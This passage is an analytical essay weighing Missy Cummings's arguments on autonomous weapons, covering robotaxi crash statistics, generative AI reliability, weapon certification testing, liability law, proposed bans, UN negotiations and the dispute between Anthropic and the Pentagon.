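Cummings's strongest case is a crash in San Francisco in late 2023, when a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi's software had predicted the collision at least seven seconds ahead, but the car sped up. It braked when it detected the pedestrian in its path, hit her anyway, and then pulled over to the kerb with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cummings says the software "forgot" the pedestrian once the cameras lost sight of her. In Cummings's framework, this is a knowledge-level failure, since most drivers who had just hit someone would know not to move the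 car.

But a crash type's share of a company's crashes doesn't measure how often its cars make errors. If a company prevented every crash except rear-end collisions, those would make up 100% of its crashes, however rare they were. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) helps show the difference. It compares Waymo's robotaxis with human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024, leaving out motorways. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles with nobody at the wheel and had 64 crashes serious enough that a reasonable person might have called the police.

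In 13 of those 64 crashes, or 20%, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in a two-vehicle collision, compared with 11% of human drivers' crashes. Per mile, though, Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often than human drivers' cars, although the sample was small enough that the true difference could be zero. These collisions made up a larger share of Waymo's crashes because its rate of other crashes was even further below the human rate. Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower, and its cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often.

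In her own study, Cummings put Waymo at about 1,000 crashes per 100 million miles, compared with 224 for the average driver, though she did not consider the comparison statistically sound. Much of the disagreement comes from what counts as a crash. For most of this period, robotaxi companies had to report any contact, while people rarely report a scraped bumper. Teoh and colleagues read the reports and judged that 78% described incidents too minor for most people to report to the police. This method is subjective, but it is fairer than counting every scrape only for robotaxis.

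In September 2026 Waymo published its own analysis of 270 million driverless miles. The company reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. The cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

Cummings rejects such comparisons because remote staff help the cars. In the 2026 paper she writes that no company operates "an actual self-driving car", and in 2025 she described people in remote centres closely monitoring the vehicles. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes a smaller role. About 70 remote agents are on duty at any time for 3,000 cars. They answer questions that the software sends rather than watching the cars continuously, and the software may reject their advice. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some US staff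 can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, but that Waymo says they have done so only in training.

Other companies give remote staff more control. In *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), Senator Edward J. Markey's office found that all seven companies it questioned use remote staff, and that Tesla's can drive a car at up to 10 mph. All seven refused to say how often staff step in. Human help can also do harm. One Waymo illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it wrong information.

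Cummings is right that these cars still depend on people, but she goes too far in calling any claim that AI drives better than humans false. With 70 people answering questions for 3,000 cars, the software must be doing nearly all the driving, and on the roads where Waymo operates, the software and its human helpers together have a much better record than human drivers. That record also counts against her 2021 view that neural networks can never be made dependable enough for safety-critical work. It is weaker evidence about war, where targets may disguise themselves and a missile cannot stop and ask for help, as a car usually can when its software is unsure.

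### How the evidence on generative AI has aged

A language model can't operate a weapon unless someone builds it into a larger system that turns its output into action. Companies have begun working towards this. Cummings cites a partnership in which the arms company Anduril planned to use OpenAI's models to detect and assess airborne threats. She objects that such models can neither plan nor reason about space. In the studies she cites, GPT-4 planned successfully in about 12% of attempts and found routes through a grid in 10.3%, or 14.7% when researchers had it visualise the grid.

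Those results come from a 2023 model. Cummings also applies one of her figures to different systems in different papers. In 2025 she gave 53.3% as the top score of image generators such as DALL-E on spatial tasks, but in the 2026 paper she gives 53% as the best that GPT-4 can do.

In February 2026, Cummings still wrote that generative AI cannot reliably solve mathematical problems. That November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson (November 2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Progress on unfamiliar puzzles has been just as quick. Leading models scored under 1% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 when it appeared in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, as Zvi Mowshowitz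 (November 2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

These systems can now do mathematics and solve problems they haven't seen before, but that doesn't show that they are reliable. Mathematicians can check a proof before relying on it, and both VP ≠ VNP proofs come with versions that a computer can verify. A drone has no comparable way to confirm that the vehicle below is really a tank. A puzzle also gives the solver accurate information, whereas an enemy would try to supply false information. Cummings told the Carnegie Council that a little tape on a 35 mph sign had made a Tesla read it as 85 mph. Neither the new proofs nor the puzzle scores test resistance to that kind of trick.

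The hallucination rates she cites are just as hard to apply to weapons. They include 28.6% for GPT-4 in scientific writing, 58% for ChatGPT in legal analysis, and 33% to 79% for two models that OpenAI released in 2025. Models given source documents to work from still had rates of 27.6% in news summaries and 68.6% in turning data into text. The rates vary so widely because they depend on the task, and none of these tasks was target identification. They are good evidence that fluent output can be false, but they don't measure how often a particular system would report a tank that isn't there.

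### Same input, different output

Another reason Cummings gives for distrusting neural networks is that they are non-deterministic, so that each run gives a different output "even with the same input". This is not true in general. A trained network is a fixed series of calculations. If the software adds no random step and performs the arithmetic in the same order, the same image produces the same answer every time.

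Chatbots' answers vary because their software usually picks each word partly at random. Suppose a model gives "tank" a probability of 70% and "truck" 30%. A program that always picks the likelier label will output "tank" on every run, while one that draws at random using those probabilities will output "truck" about three times in ten. Parallel processors can also introduce small differences by adding rounded numbers in a different order. Engineers can remove both sources of variation, but this usually makes the output slower or less varied.

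Removing sources of randomness would not make the weapon safe, because a deterministic network can misclassify the same image of a truck as a tank every time. Engineers also can't easily predict which new images it will misclassify. In the school-bus experiment, the errors appeared when the researchers turned the object slightly, without their needing to run the same picture twice. A moving drone's camera will almost never record exactly the same image again. Determinism helps investigators replay and study a failure, but it doesn't help them predict where the next one will occur.

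Rule-based systems can be dangerous too, as the Patriot's friendly-fire errors in 2003 showed. Cummings ranks AI systems by risk on a chart with danger to people on one axis and non-determinism on the other. She mentions that estimates of uncertainty could replace non-determinism. That would be the better measure, since her real fear is a confident mistake in a situation nobody tested.

### What weapons can recognise now

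By 2019 the US military had spent more than 20 years trying to build software that could recognise unmapped and moving targets, but Cummings reported in Technology and Society that the software still had high rates of false alarms. In February 2026 she wrote that the vast majority of AI in weapons still followed human-written rules, though militaries were working hard to add neural networks.

Some weapons find targets without interpreting images. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the 1990s, detects the emissions of air-defence radars and dives into them. In Cummings's terms the target is dynamic, because nobody has to know the radar's location in advance. Recognising the radar is still fairly simple because few other things emit such signals, but the Harpy cannot identify people standing beside it.

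Ukrainian forces have used small attack drones with a more limited kind of machine vision. The pilot selects a target on the screen, and the software keeps following it if jamming cuts the radio link. Following a target is easier than choosing one, because a person has already identified it. Maven goes further by picking out possible targets, but it passes them to people for approval.

None of these examples shows how well a fielded weapon can tell a tank from a truck by itself, and Cummings points out that militaries are not open about performance problems.

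## Certification, a general ban, and the prohibition on generative AI

Cummings wants militaries to prove that an autonomous weapon works before they use it. In Technology and Society she divides this process, meaningful human certification, into two layers.

Senior commanders are responsible for the first. They choose a target, such as a building or a person. When they pass the target to the unit that will attack it, they certify that it is legitimate and state the conditions under which it remains legitimate.

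The second layer concerns the weapon's design. Manufacturers and the armed services that buy from them must show that the weapon identifies targets, handles surprises and follows the rules of engagement better than people would in similar circumstances. They must also show that it has strong safeguards against hacking. Cummings thinks the Tomahawk missile already passes when its target is static and well mapped. In 2019 she thought no weapon that used machine learning to find moving targets could pass, or would be able to soon.

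Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires parties to review whether a new weapon would be unlawful. Cummings's second layer would add a minimum score for the weapon to reach, which Article 36 does not set.

She also argues that if a weapon proved better than people at handling moving targets, militaries would have "an obligation" to use it. The law partly supports her, since the same protocol requires attackers to take feasible precautions to spare civilians when choosing weapons. But a more accurate weapon can kill more people by mistake if commanders use it more often. If pilots misidentify 1% of targets in 1,000 strikes, they make ten mistakes. A weapon with half that error rate would make 15 mistakes in 3,000 strikes. Cummings recognises that such weapons might make leaders less willing to use diplomacy, and she relies on the first layer to restrain them.

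### How many tests would be enough

Cummings gives no pass mark, but a simple calculation shows what her standard would demand. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose people misidentify 1% of targets, and testers want 95% confidence that a weapon does better. A weapon that was only as good as people would get each trial right with probability 0.99, and *n* independent trials in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ. The testers need enough trials to bring that probability down to 5%:

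0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The weapon must therefore get through 299 trials without a mistake. If it makes one, the testers need 473 trials in all to reach the same confidence.

Even a weapon that misidentified 0.5% of targets, half the human rate, would have only a 22% chance of passing this test, which requires 299 trials without a mistake. To give it roughly an 80% chance, the testers would have to plan about 2,000 trials and allow up to a dozen mistakes.

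The trials must also be independent, which rules out 300 passes over the same tank on the same afternoon. The result holds only for the conditions tested. Separate proof for desert, forest and city, by day and by night, in clear air and in smoke, would cover 12 combinations and require nearly 3,600 error-free trials. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers might train a weapon on many landscapes but test it only in temperate Europe. If they keep adjusting it to do well there, it may get worse in the untested landscapes.

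Software updates raise the same problem, because retraining can change how a network behaves. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that the Pentagon's directive calls for a new review after a "substantial" update but does not define the word.

These calculations don't account for deliberate attacks. Random trials estimate how often a weapon fails in ordinary use, but an enemy will look for a disguise or software flaw that makes it fail every time. Testers would need to hire people to attack the weapon, and even if those people all failed, an enemy might still succeed.

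### Test ranges and the people to run them

Cummings wants physical test ranges because a simulator contains only the hazards its designers thought to include. Her evidence comes from self-driving cars. She writes in her 2026 paper that their developers had anticipated missed detections and planning mistakes, but not false detections or the cars' trouble with other people's unexpected behaviour, which emerged only on public roads.

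According to Cummings, state agencies have decided that putting experimental self-driving cars on the road is worth the risk of injury or death to the public. She says this reasoning "simply cannot hold for weapons deployment". A test range offers a compromise, with real vehicles, dust and weather but no people who could be killed by mistake. She admits that ranges are expensive and suggests that governments and companies share the cost.

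Testing on a range can also miss failures, as her own example of Waymo shows. The company spent years testing its cars on a closed course at a former air force base in California, but the industry still learned about many failures only in city traffic. Certification would therefore have to continue after a weapon entered service, with militaries reporting its failures. Cummings cites a precedent from the 1990s, when commercial aviation companies solved problems with new automation by sharing accident reports. But militaries, unlike airlines, have reason to keep their weaknesses from an enemy.

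Cummings wrote in February 2026 that the US government had "significantly reduced" its workforce for testing and evaluating AI. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing to cut its staff by about half, leaving 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. The armed services conduct most tests themselves, so they can still test weapons, but fewer independent staff check the results.

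Official policy also favours speed. Hiebert (2026), in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, quotes a January 2026 memo in which Hegseth called for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to military AI. Officials might well treat a tester's request for another 300 trials as such a barrier. Cummings hopes the United Nations, NATO and interested countries will develop test protocols instead.

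### Who is liable when a weapon fails

Cummings wrote in 2019 that American weapon makers are "indemnified against accidents on the battlefield", and she wants to end this. She is roughly right about the effect but imprecise about the law. Indemnifying a company means covering its losses, which the US government can do under a 1958 statute, Public Law 85-804, for contracts with unusually hazardous risks. More often, makers rely on legal defences that defeat a lawsuit before there are any losses to cover.

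The main defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine helicopter co-pilot who drowned because he could not get out after a crash. The Supreme Court held that a maker of military equipment is not liable under state law for a design defect if three things are true:

- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment met them.
- The maker warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

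Another defence applies to claims arising from combat. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), families of people killed when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner sued the US government and the makers of the ship's Aegis combat system. A federal appeals court rejected both sets of claims. Courts have since disagreed about how far the defence extends.

It isn't clear how *Boyle* would apply to a neural network. Officials can approve a drawing of an escape hatch, but nobody specifies the millions of learned numbers that determine what a network classifies as a tank, so the defence might be harder for a maker to use. Certification could make it easier, because a maker whose weapon had passed an official test could argue that the government had approved its performance. If Cummings wants both certification and liability, Congress would have to specify that a certificate does not protect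 the maker. Foreign civilians, the most likely victims, would also have to overcome *Koohi*.

### Her case against a general ban

When Cummings wrote in 2019, campaigners were asking for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Many proposals now would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the kinds of target and on where, for how long and in what situations forces may use them. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) likewise describes the draft before the UN as "banning and regulating" autonomous weapons. Cummings's four objections have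 to be judged against proposals like these.

Her first objection, that a ban would cover useful weapons such as the Tomahawk, is weak against the ICRC's proposal. A Tomahawk flying to a mapped bridge is fairly predictable and does not select people as targets, so a treaty could classify it as autonomous and still allow it.

She also worries that a ban would block future weapons that would make fewer mistakes than people. Supporters of a treaty can reply that nobody has yet produced such a weapon for moving targets, and that states could amend the treaty if somebody did. But amending it might be very hard, because the UN talks work by consensus. One government could keep an outdated ban in place, just as one can now prevent a new ban. A rule that forbade a weapon until it met a standard would avoid this problem, if states could agree on the standard.

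Cummings's remark that bans "do not stop rogue actors" is true, but rogue actors won't submit their weapons for certification either. In 2026 she gave a better example, the 1997 Ottawa Convention against anti-personnel landmines. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and the Baltic states, Finland and Poland decided in 2025 to leave because they feared Russia. Yet the convention's members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. A treaty that some powers reject can still reduce the number of weapons, though it may not last when its members feel threatened.

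Finally, Cummings argues that a ban on AI in weapons is impractical because the same AI runs smart home devices and plans routes for airliners. But a treaty can ban a use without banning the technology. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids chlorine as a weapon but lets water companies use it. Cummings's own proposal would likewise keep generative AI out of weapons but allow its use for translating documents. The main difficulty is that an inspector looking at a drone can't see whether its software will wait for a person to choose the target, and its owner could change that with an update.

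### The objection that accuracy cannot meet

Some opponents would reject these weapons even if they never made a mistake. In NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), ICRC legal adviser Georgia Hinds objects to letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions and adds, "That's not something that you can fix with better technology." If a certified drone correctly identified an enemy soldier and killed him in a lawful attack, the attack would meet Cummings's standard, but Hinds would still object because no person had decided that this man should die.

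Cummings doesn't discuss the objection in this form, but her work suggests a reply. If a frightened pilot kills someone by mistake, the victim is no better off because the pilot was human. She adds that people who kill by accident never fully recover. Artillery crews also fire at positions without knowing who is there. An opponent can answer that a gun crew can still notice a white flag or refuse to fire. Testers could check whether a weapon recognises surrender, but they can't test for the capacity to refuse, because the weapon isn't a moral agent.

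The force of the objection depends on what the commander approved. If the commander approved a particular building, a person has made the decision and the machine carries it out, but if the commander approved a description, such as armed men in a certain valley, the machine decides which men fit it. Cummings allows a commander to certify a person as a target, but she doesn't say whether a description would be enough. Anyone who accepts Hinds's view would want an answer to that before asking how accurate the weapon is.

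### The talks in Geneva

Governments took a small step towards a treaty in September 2026, when nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said the final report left out some of the progress but was a good enough basis for negotiations. By then, more than 70 states supported using the group's draft as that basis, up from 42 a year before (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). By the middle of a conference in November, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that wanted a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

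That support did not produce a mandate to negotiate. The November conference met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any state can block a decision. Russia held up the agenda on the first day, and the United States proposed five years of discussion on voluntary guidelines. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the draft changed on the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. Under the draft at about 2 a.m., states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions was no longer in the draft.

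The conference ended on November 21 with an agreement to draw up an instrument by 2028, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. States have not decided whether the instrument will be binding.

This outcome is a problem for Cummings as well as for the campaigners, because she has said since 2019 that certification should follow international standards. Governments that can't agree to negotiate about autonomous weapons are unlikely to agree soon on how often a weapon may misidentify a target. A smaller group of willing countries could write standards, but the countries that build most of the weapons might ignore them. At a 2026 summit on military AI in Spain, only 35 of 85 countries signed a joint declaration, and Hiebert lists China, Israel, Russia and the United States among those that refused.

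### Keeping generative AI out of weapons

Cummings is much stricter about generative AI. In 2025 she proposed that governments and other organisations prohibit its use to "control, direct, guide or govern any weapon", whether it runs on the weapon or somewhere else. She also rejected it as "an assistive tool" in weapons systems, and extended the prohibition to every system whose failure could injure or kill someone. Her paper mentions a man who connected ChatGPT to a gun that responded to his voice. OpenAI cut off his access. Cummings's rule would prohibit this use even though a person was giving the orders.

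Cummings doesn't think human supervision would make generative AI safe. If a model often reports things that aren't there, its supervisors must sort through many false reports in very little time. They become overloaded and prone to automation bias, so supervision is weakest when the model makes the most errors.

Cummings would lift the prohibition once researchers can reliably predict hallucinations and developers have access to real-world test facilities. She wants to know when hallucinations are likely so that engineers can address them, though she doesn't expect anyone to eliminate them. For example, if shadows in tunnels caused a car to detect objects that weren't there, brighter headlights might help. By the same reasoning, a military could keep a weapon out of fog if it knew that fog caused the errors.

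Her first condition has no threshold. Researchers might correctly predict that a model will detect a nonexistent target in one of every 20 foggy scenes, but she doesn't say whether that would be good enough. Predicting a model's errors also doesn't make it accurate. A commander could use the predictions to decide when not to deploy the weapon, but it would still have to outperform people in the situations where it was deployed.

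She supports her call for patience by pointing out that military drones had 30 years of development before the Predator entered service in 1995, while self-driving cars had four years of military research and generative AI had none. The last comparison is shaky because she dates generative AI from a 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, a different technique from the transformers behind today's chatbots. Her point that the military never put these models through its usual long testing does not depend on the date.

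### Whether the two positions fit together

In February 2026, a few months after calling for this prohibition, Cummings recommended rigorous testing of military AI "rather than outright bans", but she still called generative AI "highly unsuitable for weapons systems". These positions are compatible if "outright bans" means permanent bans on all AI in weapons. Keeping a new airliner on the ground until it passes its tests is not considered a ban on aircraft, and her moratorium can similarly be understood as certification applied strictly to a technology that nobody yet knows how to test.

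Certification depends on a particular weapon's results, whereas the moratorium excludes a whole technique. If a weapon containing a generative model made no mistakes in 3,000 varied trials, it might satisfy Cummings's 2019 standard, but her 2025 rule would keep it out of service until researchers could predict its hallucinations. She could defend this by saying that trials never cover every battlefield, but that is equally true of the ordinary vision networks she would make eligible for certification, and she says nobody can predict their false detections either. Generative models are also becoming hard to separate from vision networks, because general-purpose models that produce text can now label pictures too.

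Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who work at Harvard and the US Army War College, draw it elsewhere. They would give a military system extra oversight if it meets two criteria. It must need machine learning to function, in a way that creates risks such as misidentifying targets or failing in unfamiliar places. That machine learning must also contribute to decisions about lethal force, even if only by advising a person. Applying both rules to some familiar cases gives these results:

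| System | Extra oversight under Simmons-Edler and colleagues | Prohibited under Cummings's 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk that matches stored images without machine learning | No | No |
| Harpy drone that homes in on radar signals | No | No |
| Drone whose vision network picks out vehicles | Yes | No, but it would need certification |
| Language model that suggests targets to an analyst | Yes | Yes |

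Their definition avoids the argument over the word "autonomous" and excludes old, predictable weapons. It also covers advice, which matters because of automation bias. Like Cummings, they think nobody has made "meaningful human control" measurable, and they want international standards based on performance. Governments would test their own weapons to avoid revealing secrets, and a voluntary group of states would update the standards. The group could start without Russia's consent, but outsiders would have to trust each government's report on its own weapons.

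Simmons-Edler and colleagues reserve outright bans for particular jobs. They would forbid AI to make nuclear launch decisions or command human soldiers, whatever technique it used. Such a ban has an advantage over Cummings's moratorium because it doesn't become outdated when engineers invent a new kind of model. However, their approach would allow a language model to suggest targets once it had passed its tests.

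### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In a dispute in early 2026, Anthropic, whose Claude model the US military was using, refused to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a "supply chain risk", which shut it out of military contracting. Human Rights Watch reported that OpenAI then agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful use".

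Human Rights Watch describes Anthropic's refusal as an ethical red line. Hiebert describes it as conditional, with the company not allowing the use until its models could be relied on not to fire on civilians or friendly soldiers. That condition resembles Cummings's demand for proof and differs from the ICRC's objection, which no amount of reliability would resolve.

Cummings's 2025 rule predates the dispute and is stricter than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Anthropic objected to weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involvement, but Claude was already helping American forces plan strikes that people approved. OpenAI said its models would run only in the cloud, so nobody could build them directly into a weapon. Cummings would prohibit both arrangements wherever the model helped direct a weapon, because her rule covers remote guidance and makes no exception for human approval.
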